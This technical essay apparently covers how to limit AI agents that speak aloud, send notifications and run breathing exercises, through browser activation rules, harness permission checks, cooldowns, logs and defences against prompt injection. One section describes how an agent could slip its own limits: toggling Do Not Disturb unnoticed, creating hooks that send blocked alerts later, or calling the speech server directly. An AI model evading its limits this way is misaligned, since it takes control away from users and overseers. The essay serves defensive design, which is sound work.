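Chrome restricted speech because web pages were abusing it. *Intent to Remove* (Harrison, 2018), a proposal to Chrome's developers, reported that pages had begun using speech because Chrome was blocking other ways to play sound automatically. This happened mainly on Android, through full-page advertisements and fake system warnings. Since version 71, the speech function has produced an error if there has been no user activation (Medley, *Deprecations and removals in Chrome 71*).

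According to MDN's *Sticky activation*, pressing a mouse button, touching the screen or pressing a key counts as activation. Moving the mouse or scrolling doesn't, since people do both without intending to trigger anything. The Escape key doesn't count either, which is sensible because people usually press it to stop something.

Browsers keep two records of activation. Ahmed and Medley, in *Making user activation consistent across APIs*, describe them as a sticky bit and a transient bit:

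| Record | What it shows | When it ends | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky | The user has interacted with the page at some point | When the page closes | Vibrating a phone |
| Transient | The user has just interacted with the page | After a short time, or once the page uses it up | Opening a pop-up window |

Transient activation is close to fresh approval because it expires within seconds and each click can open only one pop-up window. It lasted about a second in Chrome when Ahmed and Medley wrote. Rousso (2022), in *increase transient activation duration to 5s*, proposed five seconds for WebKit, Safari's engine, to match other browsers.

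Chrome's speech rule uses sticky activation, which is much closer to a standing permission. A user who types one question to a web-based agent at 9 a.m. and leaves the tab open has also allowed it to speak at 5 p.m. The permission covers any sentence, including one planted by an outsider. It has also tended to last longer over time. In *Intent to Ship*, Chromestatus (2025) announced a plan for Chrome 142 to keep sticky activation when the user moves to another page of the same site.

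There was a good reason for the looser rule. In the discussion of Harrison's proposal, the developer of a vocabulary app explained that the app speaks each new word as it appears, and that students agree to this when they start a session. Requiring a click for every word would have ruined the app. Harrison replied that one gesture was enough for the whole page.

Another developer complained that the rule had broken a barcode-scanning system that had no screen, mouse or keyboard and used speech to prompt workers. The developer then realised that the scanner sends its codes as keystrokes, so the browser should treat each scan as a user's action, and the fault probably lay elsewhere. Activation proves that an input arrived but not that a person made it, because a device such as this scanner can also produce one.

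A developer who wants something stricter can check for recent activation before each sentence. MDN's *Navigator* documents the property that makes this possible:

```js
if (navigator.userActivation.isActive) {
  speechSynthesis.speak(new SpeechSynthesisUtterance(text));
} else {
  showPlayButton(text);
}
```

The developer would write the `showPlayButton` function. Without it, the check would block many wanted replies, because a model can easily take longer than five seconds to answer. It would also block the tea announcement, which comes three minutes after the request. With the button, the text stays on the screen, unspoken, until the user clicks to approve that sentence. Harrison also recommended a play button, which is probably the simplest way to get fresh approval for speech, though it is little use to someone whose hands are busy.

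Chrome reports blocked speech with the error code "not-allowed", so a harness can inform the model that the sentence never played and that retrying won't help. Firefox didn't support this code in June 2026, according to alwu's bug report *speechSynthesis 'error' should use SpeechSynthesisErrorEvent and support the 'not-allowed' error code*. A page in Firefox could detect that speech had failed but couldn't get the standard reason.

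The rule is also limited to web pages. A member of Chrome's accessibility team noted in the 2018 discussion that the rule wouldn't affect browser extensions, and some agents run as extensions. NeuroSkill's `say` command uses a voice engine outside the browser, so Chrome can't block it either. A harness for such a tool would itself have to record when the user last pressed a key or clicked, and check how long ago that was before letting the agent speak.

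## Limits that do not depend on the model

Chrome's check for a click works the same way whatever a model outputs, because the browser runs it as ordinary code. A harness can run many similar checks before it executes a tool call. ProjectDiscovery's *Hooks*, the documentation for a feature of the agent Neo, describes such checks as standing rules that apply to every matching call.

### Deny, allow, then ask

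Two rules can match the same call, so a harness needs a fixed order for them. Suppose one rule allows announcements in the kitchen and another forbids speech between 22:00 and 08:00. A kitchen announcement at 2 a.m. matches both, and it will wake the household if the harness applies the rule that allows announcements first.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend this order:

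```
if a deny rule matches:        refuse
else if an allow rule matches: run
else:                          ask the user
```

With this order, a new allow rule cannot cancel a prohibition. If an update adds a command that no rule covers, the harness asks the user instead of running it. The allow rules also reduce approval fatigue, because the user sees only requests that the other rules haven't settled.

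Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. They warn that coarse categories block harmless actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain. Speech cannot be undone, so for a speech tool only the possible damage varies. For a home loudspeaker, it is probably enough to allow a few fixed sentences, block anything about health or money, and require approval for everything else.

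### Permissions for a single turn

Cloudflare's *Actions* describes a type of tool for actions with side effects. A developer can declare which permissions a tool needs and decide at the start of each turn which ones to grant. If the model calls a tool without the right permission, the tool doesn't run and the model gets an error.

This lets the harness take the trigger into account. In the following sketch, a turn that starts with a typed message can use speech and notifications, and any other turn can only use notifications:

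```js
authorizeTurn(ctx) {
  if (ctx.body?.trigger === "typed_message") {
    return { allowed: true, grantedPermissions: ["speech", "notify"] };
  }
  return { allowed: true, grantedPermissions: ["notify"] };
}
```

The `trigger` field is illustrative, and the harness itself has to fill it in. Cloudflare grants every permission by default, so declared permissions give no protection if the developer forgets this function.

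A permission to speak for one turn still lets the model say anything in that turn. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns the user's request into a narrower permission, with a purpose, permitted arguments, a budget and an expiry time. The system reads only the channel that carries the user's request, so nothing the model writes can widen the permission. For example, "Tell me when the tea is ready" could become a permission to speak one sentence, in the kitchen, within the next five minutes.

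The harness can also check the arguments of each call against the tool's schema. A schema for speech can limit the length of the text and offer a short list of rooms. It can also leave out the volume, so the model cannot set it.

### What a cooldown prevents and what it costs

A cooldown is a minimum time between two actions of the same kind. To see its effect, take an illustrative detector that checks the headset every 5 seconds and gives a false alarm in 0.5% of the checks, independently each time. Eight hours contain 5,760 checks:

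5,760 × 0.005 = 28.8 false alarms

With a 30-minute cooldown, the harness ignores all alarms for 30 minutes after each alert. The next false alarm then takes another 200 checks on average, or 16.7 minutes, so the user gets one false alert every 46.7 minutes:

480 minutes ÷ 46.7 minutes ≈ 10 false alerts

The cooldown removes about two thirds of the false alerts, but it also blocks some real ones. Suppose a false alarm goes off at 14:00 and the user becomes severely drowsy at 14:05. Even if the detector detects the drowsiness immediately, the harness can't alert the user until 14:30, so if the episode lasts only ten minutes, the user gets no alert.

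This would happen often, because the harness spends 30 of every 46.7 minutes in a cooldown. The table shows the trade-off for ten-minute spells of drowsiness that start at random times, assuming that the detector never misses one:

| Cooldown | False alerts in 8 hours | Time spent in cooldown | Spells with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 minutes | 18 | 38% | 0% |
| 30 minutes | 10 | 64% | 43% |
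| 60 minutes | 6 | 78% | 65% |

A cooldown should therefore last no longer than the condition its trigger detects, unless the harness has another way to report a real alarm. *Hook Engine Specification*, a design document for software that runs a language model when a trigger fires, sets the default cooldown to 3,600 seconds. An hour may suit background jobs, but it would be a poor default for health warnings. The document also defines a field for the maximum number of tokens per run, but reserves it for "future enforcement", so the field does not yet limit token use.

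In practice, false alarms tend to come in clusters, and a cooldown limits how many of them reach the user. If a loose electrode spoils every reading for ten minutes, the detector may raise 120 false alarms, but the user gets only one alert.

### Daily budgets

NeuroLoop has a separate cooldown for each kind of alert, so a false alarm about focus doesn't silence a warning about heart rate. But six kinds of alert, each with the illustrative detector and a 30-minute cooldown, would together produce about 60 false alerts in eight hours. The options NeuroSkill lists for adding a hook, a trigger rule that the user or the model can create, don't include a cooldown.

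A daily budget limits the total number of alerts, but false alarms can use it up. With one such detector and a budget of four alerts, the fourth false alarm would come after about 2 hours and 37 minutes on average. The user would then get no alerts for the rest of the day, even if there were a real problem.

For this reason, the harness shouldn't discard an alert that exceeds a limit, but can add it silently to a list on the screen. Serious warnings should also have a separate limit, so that suggestions to stretch or drink water don't count against it.

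### A retry that stays silent

An idempotency key is an identifier that stays the same when a program retries an action. It prevents the repeated announcement that a lost connection can cause. Suppose the agent has to remind someone about a tablet at eight in the morning:

1. The harness creates the key `tablet:2026-12-05:morning` and records it in a ledger as pending.
2. The loudspeaker says "Take your tablet now", and the harness marks the entry as settled.
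3. The connection fails before the client receives the result, so the client sends the request again.
4. The harness finds the key in the ledger and returns the stored result without playing anything.

If the key were just the reminder's text, tomorrow's identical reminder would have the same key and never play, while a random number in the key would cause every retry to be treated as a new action. Without an explicit key, Cloudflare recognises only repeats of the same tool call, so a model that sees an error and makes a fresh call would trigger a second announcement. The harness should take the key from the reminder itself, because a model that writes its own keys could write a new one for a retry.

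Some of Cloudflare's defaults don't suit speech. An action times out after 30 seconds, and the harness then deletes the ledger entry so that a retry can run. If the tool waits for playback to finish, a 40-second announcement could time out and then play again from the start. If the program crashes during playback, the entry stays pending, and after five minutes the harness may run the action again.

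A developer can lengthen the timeout and turn off this second run, but then a crash just before playback could mean that nobody hears the reminder. With medicine, neither a repeated nor a missed reminder is acceptable. When the harness can't determine whether a reminder played, it should show a question on the screen, such as "Did you hear the eight o'clock reminder?"

### Quiet hours and expiry

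Quiet hours are a deny rule that applies only at set times of day. They are easy to get wrong because they usually cross midnight. A rule that tests for "after 22:00 and before 08:00" never applies, because no time of day meets both conditions. The correct test is "after 22:00 or before 08:00".

NeuroSkill already stores a bedtime and a wake-up time, which a harness could use. But the model can run any NeuroSkill command, including the one that changes this schedule, so the harness should keep its own copy where the model can't edit it.

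Someone who can't sleep may ask for a breathing exercise at 2 a.m., so the deny rule needs an exception for an exercise the user has just approved. The developer has to write this exception into the deny rule itself, because no allow rule can override it.

Every delayed action also needs an expiry time. If an agent on a laptop queues "Leave now for the dentist" at 17:00, just as the user closes the lid, the harness should drop the message when the user opens the laptop at 21:00. It has to check the expiry time immediately before playing the sound, because the message would not have expired yet at 17:00. It has to check quiet hours then too. If they start at 22:00, a message queued at 21:59 may not play until 22:01.

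Cloudflare lets an action wait days for approval and then runs it even if no user is connected, which works for releasing software but not for speech.

### A stop control and a log

The user needs a stop control that works even when the model is busy or malfunctioning. One key should stop the sound, empty the queue, end any exercise and cancel all pending approvals. It should also block new actions until the user lifts the block, so that the model can't retry the interrupted call.

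Kosmyna and Hauptmann want users to be able to switch their agent off, but closing NeuroLoop is probably not enough. The hooks belong to the NeuroSkill app, which keeps running, so they could still send notifications. A complete off switch has to cover both programs.

A log lets the user find out afterwards why the agent acted. Each entry needs the trigger, the exact text and the outcome:

```json
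{ "time": "14:00:05", "trigger": "drowsiness alarm", "tool": "notify",
  "text": "You may be getting tired.", "decision": "allowed",
  "outcome": "handed to the system; no response" }
```

When a hook fires, NeuroSkill records details including the hook's name, the matching label, the time, the command and the text, but the record has no field for the outcome. PACE also records calls that are blocked, cancelled or uncertain in outcome, and it never rewrites an entry.

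A log of the harness's decisions can be wrong about what happened. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, point out that a log can record a block even though the data arrived by another route, so they checked the files and the data the servers received. A developer can check speech the same way by recording the room with a microphone for an afternoon and comparing the recording with the log.

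### Why an agent must not control its own limits

A model can get around a limit such as NeuroSkill's Do Not Disturb mode. By default, the mode turns on when the user's average focus score over 60 seconds exceeds 60 out of 100. According to NeuroSkill, the command to turn it off bypasses this threshold and takes effect immediately. A model can turn the mode off, send a notification and turn the mode on again, so the user may not notice the change.

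The model can also use hooks to get around a limit. If the harness blocks a notification, the model can create a hook that sends one later. The hook runs in the NeuroSkill app, so a harness that counts only the model's calls would not count that notification. Loosening the distance threshold on an existing hook has a similar effect, because the hook then fires more often.

NeuroLoop's read-only core is a good safeguard in principle, because the agent can't rewrite any limit inside it. But Kosmyna and Hauptmann don't list what the core contains. According to NeuroSkill, NeuroLoop's alert cooldowns are in `toast.ts` and its protocol runner is in `protocol.ts`. Anyone who adapts the system should check that the agent can't edit either file.

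Protecting the files isn't enough if the model can reach the loudspeaker by another route. NeuroSkill's sample requests to its local server contain no password. A model with a shell could send `say` straight to the server and bypass a cooldown in the harness. The limits are safer in a separate program that runs under a different user account and alone has access to speech and notifications. The agent can then send requests to this program but can't change its settings.

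Some systems let an agent tighten its own limits. Progent, described by Singh and Srinivasa, checks every change to its rules and requires approval for any that would let the agent do more. This works well for file access, but fewer alerts aren't always safer. A model that turns on Do Not Disturb or deletes a hook reduces interruptions, but it may also silence a warning that the user relies on. The user should therefore approve changes that reduce alerts as well as changes that add them.

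### Rules that track where text came from

If a web page contains a prompt injection, the agent may speak the planted words without breaking any limit described so far, for example at noon, at normal volume and within the daily budget. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes a growing group of defences that track where information came from and whether it may influence a sensitive action.

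*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives every piece of data an integrity label. The user's request is labelled trusted, a public web page is labelled untrusted, and any combination of the two is untrusted. Once an untrusted page is in the model's context, everything the model writes is therefore untrusted too, and fixed code blocks any consequential action.

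Blocking speech based on web content prevents a page from controlling what the agent says. But it also leaves someone who asks "When does the pharmacy close?" without a spoken answer, because the answer comes from a web page.

FIDES reduces this problem by keeping the page out of the main model's context. A second model, which has no tools, reads the page and can return only an answer in a fixed form, such as a time of day. The harness could insert that time into a prepared sentence, such as "The pharmacy closes at 18:30." The page could still supply a wrong time, but the rest of the sentence would stay as prepared.

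*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes PACT, a system that checks each argument of a tool call separately. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page may influence the body of the email but not the recipient. PACT therefore gives each argument a role, such as target, command or content, and applies stricter rules to targets and commands.

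PACT needs a change before it suits speech. The room resembles the recipient of an email and the spoken text resembles the body, so PACT would let a web page supply the words. Fan and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover harmful text in a permitted content field. With a loudspeaker, the text is usually the dangerous part, and it can also act as a command if another voice assistant is listening. Developers should therefore restrict the source of the text as strictly as the source of a recipient. They could limit it to the user's request, a prepared sentence, or a page that the user has asked to hear. Before reading a page aloud, the agent can say "The page reads" so that everyone in the room knows where the words come from.

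The labels also have to be kept when the agent stores data. In *Kairos* (2026), whatever the agent writes inherits the labels of everything it has already read. In NeuroLoop, such a rule would cover the memory file, the labels on recordings and the hooks. A hook that the model created after reading an untrusted page would remain untrusted, so it couldn't trigger speech a week later.

Rules based on where data came from can't protect the model's judgement. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this protection the least developed part of agent security. If false reviews convince a model that a restaurant is dirty, it may choose "no" when limited to a yes-or-no answer, and rules about sentences or recipients won't detect the error.

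### Measured benefits and lost usefulness

Several of these systems have results on AgentDojo, a set of tests in which agents do office tasks while reading planted instructions. The table also includes PACE, which Li and colleagues tested on eight benchmarks, and Singh and Srinivasa's experiment with a restrictive sandbox. The Progent figures come from Singh and Srinivasa's review of earlier work.

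| System | Protection against attacks | Effect on useful work |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Stopped every attack, given suitable rules | 6.3% loss from its data-hiding methods, measured with the rules off |
| Progent | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Completed tasks fell from 79.4% to 76.3% |
| PACT | Stopped every attack on the three strongest of five models | Completed 38.1–46.4% of tasks |
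| PACE | Lowest or joint lowest attack success in 76 of 79 comparisons | Lost at most 3 percentage points |
| Restrictive sandbox | No harm observed | Completed 6 of 8 harmless runs in one test and 12 of 24 in another |

These figures suggest that fixed code can stop most known attacks, but they differ on how much useful work it prevents. In Fan and colleagues' tests, CaMeL, an earlier system, completed well below half of the tasks, 8–16 percentage points fewer than PACT. Singh and Srinivasa cite a figure of 77% for CaMeL, compared with 84% without any defence. The tests used different models and rules, which can change the results a great deal.

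The version of PACE that Li and colleagues tested can restore a call that one of its checks has blocked, so their strictest guarantee doesn't apply to it. An adaptive attacker failed in all 30 attempts to make this version exceed the user's authority, but that test was small.

Part of PACT's loss comes from labelling errors. On 20 real tools, its automatic labels were right about an argument's role 87.1% of the time and about the origin of data 77.4% of the time. One speech tool, one notification tool and one protocol tool have perhaps a dozen arguments in total, so a developer can assign the roles by hand, which should avoid many of the role errors.

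Singh and Srinivasa's main finding also applies to loudspeakers. When a program outside the sandbox sent uploads to an approved address, the useful reports arrived again, but so did secrets that an attacker had added to them. A filter that blocked complete lines from the secret file let every useful upload through, but two attacks got past it by sending only the secret value. Similarly, permission to use the kitchen loudspeaker doesn't make every sentence suitable to be heard there, and a filter that looks for the exact text of a clinic's message will miss a paraphrase.

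### Harmful combinations of permitted actions

Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, object that fixed rules miss harm caused by several actions that are each harmless alone. In an example they observed with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a user asks an agent to copy a settings file into a new project and later to publish the project on GitHub. Both requests are ordinary, but if the file contains a secret key, the agent publishes the key.

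A fixed rule can stop an agent from publishing a file that contains a key only by forbidding all network access, and users would probably switch such a rule off quickly. One proposal is to choose the rules for each call according to what has happened in the session. The agent then can't publish a file that contains a key, but it can still publish the rest of the project.

A test compared this method with a fixed sandbox in three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. The sandbox blocked one of the three harmless versions and let through two of the three harmful ones. The method got all six right. This result is promising, but the test was very small, and a trusted source supplied the right rules in every case. In real use, someone has to write those rules or have a model generate them.

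The objection also applies to speech. An agent that reads the user's messages and makes announcements in the kitchen can reveal a diagnosis to a guest, even though each action is harmless on its own. Limiting the number of announcements doesn't prevent this, because a single announcement can reveal the diagnosis.

The harness can handle known combinations with rules that depend on earlier calls. For example, after the agent has read private messages, the harness can let it speak only prepared sentences until the session ends. The tea announcement still works, and a summary of the day goes to the screen instead. Such rules are ordinary code that the model can't override, but the developer has to think of each combination in advance.

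Adam and colleagues also note that a refusal late in a series of calls leaves the earlier effects in place. They suggest grouping calls so that either all of them take effect or none do. This is impossible for a breathing exercise because the steps the user has already followed cannot be undone, and a refusal at step 12 could leave the user holding their breath. The harness therefore has to check every step before the first one starts.

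### An example policy for three tools

This policy is for someone who shares a home, wears a headset at a desk and has a loudspeaker in the kitchen. Any detector mentioned in the reasons is the illustrative one with 0.5% false alarms. The numbers are starting points, and the user should review them against the log after a month.

| Tool | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Only after a request from the user | Speech reaches everyone nearby, and most alarms about rare states are false |
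| Speech | 30 words | Lasts 12 seconds at 150 words a minute |
| Speech | 20 seconds between the starts of two messages | Leaves 8 seconds for a reply after the longest message |
| Speech | 10 messages a day | More than timers and reminders usually need, so an eleventh suggests a fault |
| Speech | Expires 2 minutes after it is due | Allows for a short queue, but few people will have come or gone |
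| Notification | 3 suggestions a day, at mealtimes | Three batches a day worked better than hourly ones in the trial in India |
| Notification | 30-minute cooldown for each kind of warning | Cuts false alerts from 29 to about 10 in 8 hours |
| Notification | Cooldown ends early, once, after 12 alarms in 24 checks | Random errors almost never do this in two minutes; the harness also requires a good signal |
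| Notification | 4 warnings a day with sound, then silent ones | If the limit is reached often, the detector needs adjusting |
| Notification | Warnings expire after 1 minute | The detector has made 12 new checks by then |
| Protocol | 5 minutes in total | Covers the four-minute version of box breathing |
| Protocol | At least 4 seconds per step | Leaves time for a three-second instruction, and allows 75 steps at most instead of NeuroLoop's 200 |
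| Protocol | Breath holds of 4 seconds at most; no forceful breathing | The upper end of NeuroSkill's own guideline |
| Protocol | Approval expires after 60 seconds | The user is probably still sitting down |
| Protocol | 1 unrequested offer a day | A second offer puts pressure on someone who has refused |
| All | No sound from 22:00 to 08:00, except in an exercise the user has just approved | Leaves an hour on either side of sleep from 23:00 to 07:00 |
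| All | Log entries last 30 days | Long enough for a monthly review of what are often private messages |

The five-minute limit excludes some legitimate exercises. NeuroSkill describes a relaxation exercise of about 15 minutes, in which the user repeats phrases about warmth and heaviness. The user could approve a longer limit for that exercise alone.

Some rules are not numeric limits. The harness checks deny rules first, then allow rules, and asks the user about any action that neither covers. It fixes the volume and sets how intrusive each notification is, within the operating system's controls. It shows text from outside sources on the screen and reads it aloud only if the user has asked to hear it. After the agent has read private messages, it can speak only prepared sentences. Each reminder has an idempotency key, so a repeated request doesn't create a duplicate. The user can stop everything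 with a single keypress, and only the user's account can change the settings.

Suppose the detector raises a drowsiness alarm at 21:50. The user gets a notification with a sound because it is the first warning of the day. The model then tries to say the same thing aloud, but the harness blocks it because nobody asked for speech. At 22:10 the user types a request for a breathing exercise. The harness checks all the steps, shows them on the screen and starts the exercise after the user agrees. A parcel announcement during the exercise appears silently on the screen.
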